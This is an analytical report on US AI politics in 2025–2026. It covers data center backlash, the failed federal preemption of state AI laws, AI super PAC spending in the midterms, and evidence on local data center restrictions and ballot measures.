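Views of AI could become more partisan. A POLITICO poll in February 2026 found that people's opinions of data centers swing when they hear that a project is associated with Trump (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). In an AP-NORC poll, the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41 percent to 53 percent in a year, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue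 where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

Environmental protection in the United States once had support from both parties. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and large majorities of both parties voted to strengthen the Clean Air Act in 1990. In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out that environmentalism is more partisan in the United States than in other countries, and more so than it was there in the 1980s. Causes that also operate elsewhere, such as conservative ideology, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Heninger blames particular choices by politicians and campaigners between the 1980s and 2008 that allied the environmental movement with the Democrats.

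If Heninger is right, the politics of AI could also depend on which allies its opponents choose, though the theory is hard to test on a single country's history. An alliance with Democrats might look attractive after 2026. In a poll for the campaign group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But opponents of AI already include conservative Christian groups and Republican attorneys general, who would resist such an alliance.

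### The moral-panic argument

Some critics believe the public is overreacting to AI, as in a moral panic, where outrage far exceeds the actual harm. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, a moral panic begins when the media exaggerate a fairly minor incident. Politicians and other authorities then condemn some group as a threat to society, experts offer remedies, and governments adopt harsh measures that can outlast the fear.

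Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the reaction to AI resembles such a panic, with two differences. The target is an imaginary, all-powerful machine instead of a marginalized group, and the loudest alarm comes from the heads of the companies that build AI. In their view, warning that a product could destroy civilization also advertises its power, distracts from pollution, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and can justify licensing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, saying that talk of "rogue" AI made OpenAI's security failures look like the unpredictable behavior of a machine.

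Their argument depends on the warnings being good for business. Warnings can attract investors, but they have also hurt the companies politically. Persily said that executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to people's anxiety about AI. Mamo argued that executives had predicted widespread job losses but failed to explain how AI could benefit ordinary people. If the companies were using alarm to win favorable treatment, the tactic had partly backfired by 2026.

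Reason calls the turn against data centers a "high-salience moral panic". Luccioni and LaCroix instead describe campaigns against data centers, along with strikes and copyright lawsuits, as a direct reaction to material problems such as strained power grids and lost water. Persily likewise warned against dismissing voters' objections to data centers as irrational, although he thinks wider fears about AI affected how people saw the data centers.

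The polls support the view that most grievances are concrete. People who oppose data centers mainly mention water, energy, pollution and bills, and less often a general fear of AI. Opposition to data centers also rose in 2026 while opinions of AI hardly changed, which suggests that a panic about AI was not the cause. But a concrete complaint can still be exaggerated. A University of Houston poll found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. The effect on bills depends on who pays for the new power plants and lines, which most of those voters could not have known.

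## Parties, campaign money and the fight over state AI laws

Congress can turn public worry about AI into national rules, or it can stop the states from making their own. Since 2025, most of the political fight has been over whether states can make their own rules. The president wants to restrain the states, and some owners of social media platforms have been prominent allies of his.

### Platform owners and President Trump

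Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, bought Twitter in 2022 and spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024. Meta suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but four years later it gave $1 million to his inauguration and ended its American fact-checking program.

These relationships affected policy. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that Mark Zuckerberg started the talks that led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 and circulated language that was included in it. The accord relies on companies' promises about safeguards, outside audits and board oversight, and creates no regulator. Musk signed it, despite a public break with Trump the year before. Executives without a social media platform also supported Trump. Greg Brockman, the president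 of OpenAI, personally gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates).

Such ties helped politicians present AI as a question of who holds power. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, warned of "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent". Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said the big technology companies had "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy". Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes both and argues that a few executives wrote the rules of social media in their own interest and now want to do the same for AI. That history applies more to Meta, Google and Musk's companies than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not grow out of social networks. But Brockman's donation let critics make a similar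 complaint about OpenAI without mentioning social media.

Candidates drew on social media more directly when they talked about children. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, said in February 2026 that candidates were responding to parents' worries about screen time and mental health, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns*. Mallory McMorrow, then running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed banning phones in classrooms and forbidding chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

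### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would be hard to comply with and would hold back innovation. The ban was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

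Republicans had put the ban on state AI laws in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions from such bills if they are mainly about policy other than the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband money. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a state that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans still worried that popular internet grants were at risk, and that others thought their states already had good AI laws.

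The opposition was unusually broad. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* also lists the House Freedom Caucus, the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation and more than 140 civil society groups. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show and told viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He also texted Trump, urging him to stay neutral, according to Cheddar.

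Many opponents compared the ban to how the government had treated social media. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, pointed out in an interview that Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 but did not have to testify before Congress until 2018 (Anzalone, 2025, *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes*). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, said the last decade had shown that it was "difficult, maybe even impossible, to catch up with this tech sector". Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the ban "Section 230 on steroids".

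Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did the most to decide the outcome. She was one of four Republicans who openly opposed the ban from the start of the Senate debate, but she agreed to a compromise with Cruz. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that the compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. A law would have kept its exemption only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a letter, 130 organizations warned that this condition could still doom state laws protecting children. Cruz refused to remove the condition and Blackburn abandoned the deal, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

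Blackburn explained her decision in a speech on 1 July. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, citing first Congress's failure to pass an online privacy law. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. She also said the provision could let the industry keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

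The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But the ban was probably already in trouble. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, the four Republican critics were enough for a majority of 51.

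This episode is the best evidence that regret over social media changed a decision about AI. Blackburn had worked for years on children's safety online, and she cited Congress's record as her reason for changing sides. But her votes and statements don't show that she wanted to slow AI development. She was defending the states' power to protect children and performers, and musicians are an important constituency in Tennessee. Her decision may also have hurt the bills she cared about. The IAPP reported that it frustrated leaders of both commerce committees, who had signaled they would turn to children's legislation next.

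### Later attempts at preemption

Within months, technology lobbyists and the administration were trying again to ban state AI laws, this time through a defense spending bill, UnHerd (2025) reported in November. Republican leaders left the ban out. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

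On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem. He also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the plan depended on winning in court or pressuring states into backing down.

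The order does not seem to have deterred many state legislators. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In June 2026, the Illinois legislature voted almost unanimously to send its governor a bill that would make developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. State bills had also become narrower after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones, such as proposals to hold developers responsible for biased systems.

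As of mid-June, ABC News had found no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money from one over an AI law. By late October, Colorado's AI law was being fought over in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

Some members of Congress tried to trade preemption for federal rules. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt only state laws on the development of AI, and only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would override, for example, a California requirement that companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan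 AI regulation bill*. In return, the draft included federal measures against catastrophic risks.

Within a year, the proposals for preemption had shrunk from a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation to a three-year ban on one kind. The Blackburn-Cruz compromise had exempted laws on children's online safety, and the White House said it would not use the executive order to target state laws protecting children. Child-safety campaigners had apparently made those laws too popular to oppose openly. But state rules on developing frontier models, which are the state laws most likely to affect the pace of AI development, had weaker protection.

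The June draft still drew objections from both parties and from outside groups. The AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, opposed its preemption of state AI laws, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group. A commission of House Democrats said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, supported preemption but wanted a different committee to write the bill. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

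Attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had failed by December 2026, so the states remained free to legislate. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though they think a federal standard has become more likely.

### The AI super PACs

The same dispute divided the industry's campaign money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

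Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Employees of AI companies organized a much smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collected small donations.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including more than $21 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's safety law for frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million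 supporting him.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have punished an author of state regulation, but the result did not give it an opponent of regulation in Congress. The race also drew news coverage of the spending itself. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become. Also in October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

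The table lists some of the main contests, with figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
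| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her in the general election (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout lost |
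| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican (Public First) | Evans lost |

Every Republican in the table lost, whichever side of the AI debate was spending. Democrats won both houses that year, so the losses are little evidence of whether voters disliked the source of the money.

### Win rates and safe seats

Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who won. This rate is easy to inflate: a committee could reach 90 percent by spending $10,000 on each of 90 certain winners while losing ten expensive races. It can also back likely winners to reward friends of the industry.

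Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, is the model for the AI super PAC networks. A spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Its count differs slightly from Fairshake's, but it finds that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Although Fairshake won most of its races, about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

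The day after the election, White counted 12 competitive races with a known winner in which AI or crypto groups had spent money. The groups' side lost nine of them. Across all 12, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

White's count is a better guide than Fairshake's rate, but it reflects crypto spending more than AI spending. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing side's money on one race, for the Senate in Ohio. Without Ohio, the losing side received less than $11 million, well below what the winners received. AI groups had spent money in six of the nine lost races, usually far less than in South Carolina. White also counts AI money as one side, while acknowledging that there were two. Public First, for example, helped to defeat Evans in Colorado, which its rivals would probably not count as a win.

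Even a win rate limited to close races doesn't measure the effect of money, because super PACs choose whom to support. Lawmakers may also change their positions to avoid becoming a target. A count of wins doesn't capture that influence, though defeats like these probably weaken it.

### The midterm result

Democrats took the House and the Senate on 3 November. They gained seven Senate seats, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, and more than two dozen House districts. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says opposition to data centers helped shape key races. On the same night, voters in many places restricted data centers through ballot measures.

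South Carolina had the most explicit campaign about data centers. Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won, despite Leading the Future's spending. Data centers were also a central issue in Ohio and Texas, where Democrats won the Senate races and the governorships.

Factors other than data centers also helped the Democrats win in those two states. Sherrod Brown, who won in Ohio, had already served three terms in the Senate, and the record spending against him came from an industry that opposed him for its own reasons. In Texas, James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, whom the Republican-controlled Texas House had impeached on corruption charges in 2023, although the state senate acquitted him.

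The size of the national swing also suggests broader causes. High prices, the war with Iran and anger about corruption hurt Republicans almost everywhere, and voters in exit polls ranked prices and corruption well above data centers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write that AI was "rarely the headline" in the campaign, and Franzen sees no single Democratic mandate on AI. Comparing similar counties with and without proposed data centers would be more informative than the statewide results. It would still be hard to separate the effect of data centers from that of prices, because candidates blamed data centers for higher electric bills.

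### Proposals for the next Congress

Democrats began planning AI bills within days. Chuck Schumer, who was expected to become Senate majority leader, said he would prioritize protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a single "mega" bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and the law to make clear when companies are liable for harm.

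AI even became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggesting a special committee. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a joint committee of both houses. Giella (2026) reports that he also praised the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2021 antitrust bill aimed at the large online platforms, so part of his AI agenda came directly from the techlash.

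Several bills already have sponsors from both parties. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" that a human can activate. Trahan and Obernolte have promoted another bill, the Frontier Act, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

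Few of these proposals are meant to slow AI development, though required tests could delay a model's release. John Hickenlooper goes further and suggests that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He has also proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company, and Trump has shown interest in a smaller version.

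Investors took the possibility of new rules seriously. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith put the losses over several days at $2.5 trillion. But Claims Journal reported that investors also worried that AI spending would not pay off, so the fall can't be read as a forecast of regulation.

### Why so little has become federal law

In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. Yet in August, Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills, still listed many of them as "introduced". The Senate passed a bill in January that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, but the House had not passed it by August.

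Party leaders can keep a popular bill from reaching a vote. In September 2026, after warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". Democrats will control the schedule from January, but Hickenlooper expects them to have at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and many House Republicans.

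*The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reports that lawmakers also disagree about what the rules should be. "Guardrails" can mean a water limit for data centers, a ban on companion bots for children or a license to train a frontier model. Agreement is harder still because many Republicans want preemption of state laws in exchange for federal rules, while unions, civil liberties groups and many Democrats think that concedes too much.

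These obstacles explain how resistance could be strong enough to defeat the ten-year ban yet too weak to pass much legislation of its own. The ban's opponents only had to agree that states should keep their powers, which Bannon's audience and the AFL-CIO could both support without agreeing on a single rule for AI companies. Delay is also less risky for politicians because voters care less about AI than about prices.

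A crisis might change this. Solender points out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in the term after the pandemic's first year and the attack on the Capitol. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Claims Journal that the chance of AI legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He suggested that Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, which would be harder for Trump to veto. The industry's allies tried the same method in 2025 to preempt state AI laws.

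Any federal law passed before 2029 will probably need either Trump's consent or an unusually large number of Republicans willing to vote against him. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto favors a light-touch law. If so, a federal law may have to include some limit on what the states can do.

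## Local restrictions on data centers and their effect on construction

While Congress argued over AI, towns and counties adopted hundreds of restrictions on data centers. These restrictions are the clearest case of political resistance to AI turning into rules. It is harder to tell how much construction they have prevented, because most are less than a year old and some exempt projects already under way.

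### How a data center gets approved

A developer usually starts by privately buying options on land, which give it the right to buy a site later at an agreed price, and talking to officials and the electric utility about power lines, water and tax breaks. These talks are often confidential, so residents may not hear of a project until their officials have been discussing it for months. Miklian cites research on Oregon, where companies and officials negotiated incentives, electricity and land use together, which made projects look settled before residents could object.

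The public part of a data center project usually starts with zoning. If a site's zoning doesn't allow a data center, the local government has to vote on a change, normally after a hearing. Residents have the most power at this point because officials can refuse. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Phoenix after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. If the zoning already allows data centers, a developer can build "by right", and there may be no vote for residents to influence.

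The developer also needs a contract with the utility and permits for construction and backup generators. Permits generally give it the right to build under the rules in force when it received them, so a later pause or zoning change won't stop the project. Officials also become less willing to stop a project as it advances, because they would have to reverse their own decisions.

Opponents can still go to court, vote out the officials or contest the project's supply of power and water. In Prince William County, Virginia, activist groups filed at least three lawsuits against a $24.7 billion development. Residents of nearby Fairfax County failed to keep out a smaller data center, then fought the substation and power lines it would need. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the drilling of wells for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Data center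 controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in 2023, and the new board canceled a $100 million project the next month.

### A pause in Birmingham, Alabama

On 3 March 2026, Birmingham's city council unanimously approved a 180-day pause on new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. Residents and environmental advocates had asked for a pause after hearing about plans for a large data center.

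The pause covered only applications filed after that date. Two projects already in permitting, an expansion by the company DC Blox and an "AI Factory" planned by Nebius, could continue under the old rules. The vote gave people time to press for a say in future projects, but it didn't help those who wanted to stop these two.

In June the council voted 6 to 3 to replace the pause with permanent rules. *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate* (Blevins, 2026) lists some of the 20 conditions a large data center must now meet, including a distance of 500 feet from residential districts, closed-loop cooling, and noise studies before and after construction. Several residents objected that the rules set no numerical limit on noise, and one told the council that a noise study without a limit is "simply paperwork."

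The bigger dispute was about hearings. The council dropped a requirement for an additional public review of every project, including those that met all the conditions. Officials said that requiring this extra approval for compliant projects could expose the city to claims of arbitrary zoning. "We cannot ban data centers," said Hunter Garrison, of the mayor's office. David Butler, a resident, complained that the next developer "simply files a permit". A developer willing to accept the conditions may therefore face less uncertainty in Birmingham than before the campaign began.

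### Projects and restrictions across the country

Miklian matched an inventory of 2,191 data center projects to a list of local restrictions. Between January 2017 and October 2026, local governments in 445 counties adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. The law firm McGuireWoods had counted more than 100 local governments with restrictions in August, but that was a minimum and probably missed many small townships. Miklian's total may be somewhat too high, because the list's compilers had flagged 234 of the 603 entries for further checks.

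More than half of the counties with a restriction (256 of 445) had no data center project on record. Fort Payne, Alabama, approved a six-month pause before any developer had submitted a proposal (Blevins, 2026, *Cullman, Fort Payne join growing list of Alabama cities*). Some of the 256 counties may have had a project in confidential talks. In others, no company may have wanted to build, in which case the restriction did not affect the industry. Counties with a project on record were still more likely to adopt a restriction (27 percent did, compared with 10 percent of the rest).

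Restrictions also tended to come soon after an announcement. In an ordinary month, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction. In the first six months after a developer announced a project, the monthly chance of a first restriction was about 1.8 percentage points higher. After that, it was less than half a point higher than in an ordinary month.

To see whether restrictions reduced construction, Miklian looked at 898 projects with a known county and announcement date. He classed a restriction as early if any government in the county adopted it in the month of the announcement or the five months after. He then compared the share of projects that had started construction by October 2026.

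| Projects | Number | Started construction | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.9 points lower |
| Early restriction, with earlier opposition on record | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points lower |
| Early restriction, with no earlier opposition on record | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points lower |

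The raw gap of about 31 points is misleading because developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026. Those projects had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the others had years. Miklian therefore used a regression that compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for their reported electrical capacity. The gap shrank to 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 16.8 points lower to 2 points higher. The data are consistent with a large reduction in construction or with no effect.

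Miklian had expected the largest gap where residents had organized before the vote, but found the opposite. He suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to fight, but a pause that covers only new applications doesn't stop a project that has already applied. Birmingham fits this explanation. But the result depends on one construction start among 39 projects, and on four databases of protests and campaign groups that may have missed considerable opposition in some counties.

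Two other problems make it hard to tell what effect the restrictions had. First, developers canceled 24 of the 110 restricted projects, but ten of those cancellations came before the restriction, so the restriction can't have caused them. Another six came in the same month as the restriction. Second, Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, although a city's ordinance doesn't apply outside the city. He also counted a Nebius project in Independence, Missouri, as restricted even though the city had expressly exempted it. Leaving that project out changes the estimate only slightly, to 8.8 points, but there may be others like it.

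The study could also miss some of the effect. If developers never propose a project in a county because of its restriction, no project appears in the data. Measuring this deterrent effect would require knowing which sites companies had considered and rejected.

### Where Miklian's abstract goes too far

In the abstract, Miklian makes three claims that his results do not support. One is that awareness spreads strongly to neighboring counties. A county's monthly chance of adopting a restriction rose by an estimated 5.8 percentage points when a neighboring county that shared an opposition group adopted one. But the 95 percent interval runs from a 1.2-point decrease to a 12.7-point increase, and the estimate depends on five adoptions. Miklian calls this test inconclusive later in the paper.

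The records of shared groups are also weak. When language models checked 100 entries in the tracker of opposition groups against excerpts from their sources, the excerpts fully supported the naming of the group in seven cases and partly in ten.

Miklian also writes that "successful resisters" were most likely to act within six months, and in the introduction that early restrictions were the most effective at halting construction. His timing results show when counties adopted restrictions, but not whether construction stopped. The main construction analysis compares projects under early restrictions with all other projects, including those that faced a later restriction and those that faced none, so it doesn't show that acting early works better than acting late.

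Counties with and without news coverage later adopted restrictions at almost the same rate (11 of 82 and 10 of 82), which is evidence against the third claim, that access to local media triggers more successful resistance. Coverage did come earlier in places with more news outlets. In counties with at least three outlets, reporters had covered 60 percent of projects by the time the projects entered the records, compared with 40 percent elsewhere. The earlier coverage seems to have given residents more time to take part.

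### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters decided many restrictions directly on 3 November 2026. The election reference site Ballotpedia counts 41 local measures and says voters favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 in favor of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers.

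Miklian counts 42 ballot questions, and the side favoring restriction won all of them. He leaves out Harwood's measure because it covered industry in general, not data centers specifically. His list has the same number of defeated measures as Ballotpedia's but two more approved ones. The lists must differ in other ways too, because Ballotpedia's measures come from ten states and Miklian's from eight. Restriction won overwhelmingly by either count.

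The side favoring restrictions received between 60 and 88 percent of the vote, with a median of 77 percent. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted for Trump in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77 percent of the two-party vote, 80 percent voted against data centers. In Granville, Ohio, which Kamala Harris had carried, 82 percent did.

The measures varied widely in strength. Five were complete bans and twelve were partial bans, some of which covered only large data centers. Ten of Miklian's 42 questions were advisory and therefore not binding. One measure in Perry, Ohio, only required financial guarantees from developers who wanted certain tax breaks. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a document guiding the village's negotiations with the company EdgeConneX, which set the project back but did not prohibit it.

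The places that voted were also not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026), so opponents in those places had already organized well enough to collect signatures. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures on Ballotpedia's list (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Still, voters also sided against the industry on all six measures decided earlier in 2026. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent chose to require a public vote before the city creates large tax districts (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, 2026).

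A ballot measure can affect developers before anyone votes. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, wrote that a proposed ban in Monterey Park, California, had already produced a "chilling effect" on building. Opponents can also use a referendum to overturn a decision. In Frederick County, Maryland, they gathered enough signatures to challenge an ordinance that set aside 2,600 acres for data centers.

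### Estimates of blocked and delayed investment

The best-known estimates of the damage to the industry all come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. The project sells detailed reports on opposition to data centers, and a large total makes those reports look more useful. However, it publishes its definitions and warns against blaming every delay on opponents.

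Data Center Watch first estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025, a total of $64 billion. A project counts as blocked if officials refused it or the developer withdrew it because of local opposition. If the developer later proposes a similar project nearby, Data Center Watch still counts the original as blocked and treats the proposal as a new project. Tract's withdrawn project in Arizona accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion, although three months later Tract announced a similar project in the same area with the local mayor's support. Without the Arizona project, the blocked total is less than $4 billion.

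A project counts as "delayed" if opposition has disrupted its original timeline and the developer is still seeking approval, but in practice the label covers very different situations. More than half of the $46 billion was the Prince William County development, which was held up by litigation. Another $3 billion was a project near Richmond, Virginia, that county officials had approved in October 2024. A data center in Santa Clara, California, was listed for a five-month delay, and its $79 million value was what the developer had paid for the property.

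The consultancy Exponent (2025) points out that Data Center Watch compiled its report partly with large language models and did not attribute every delay to activists. Exponent also says that local groups had not opposed several of the large blocked projects. This claim seems to be a misreading, since the report describes local objections to all 16 projects on its list.

Later estimates are larger but harder to check because the public summaries don't list the projects. The 2025 figures below come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, and the 2026 figures come from its *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

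| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | "Dozens" | $156 billion (also given as $152 billion) |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

These figures shouldn't be added together, because the periods overlap and a project that stays in dispute may appear more than once. The dollar totals also depend heavily on a few very large projects. Project Jupiter alone is worth more than everything blocked or delayed in 2025. The totals can't be compared with the more than $700 billion that five large technology companies expected to spend on American data centers in 2026, because a project's announced value may cover many years of construction.

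Data Center Watch reported that opposition blocked or delayed 66 percent of the projects it tracked in spring 2025. These projects had already drawn protests, so the rate among all data center projects must have been lower.

The number of opposition groups is probably a better sign of the trend. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but only to 843 in the following quarter. The value of disrupted projects fell by almost half in that quarter, perhaps because developers had begun to avoid places hostile to data centers, or because fewer very large projects came up for a decision.

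### Extensions and statewide halts

Governments can extend a moratorium. DeKalb County, Georgia, added 100 days to its pause in June 2026 to give officials and residents more time to review new rules, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium another 100 days* (2026). In Miklian's data, governments had extended 46 restrictions and replaced 30, while 19 had expired and six had been withdrawn. Some councils choose shorter pauses than campaigners want. Memphis, where Elon Musk's AI company has a large data center, rejected a one-year pause in October and chose a shorter one, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026).

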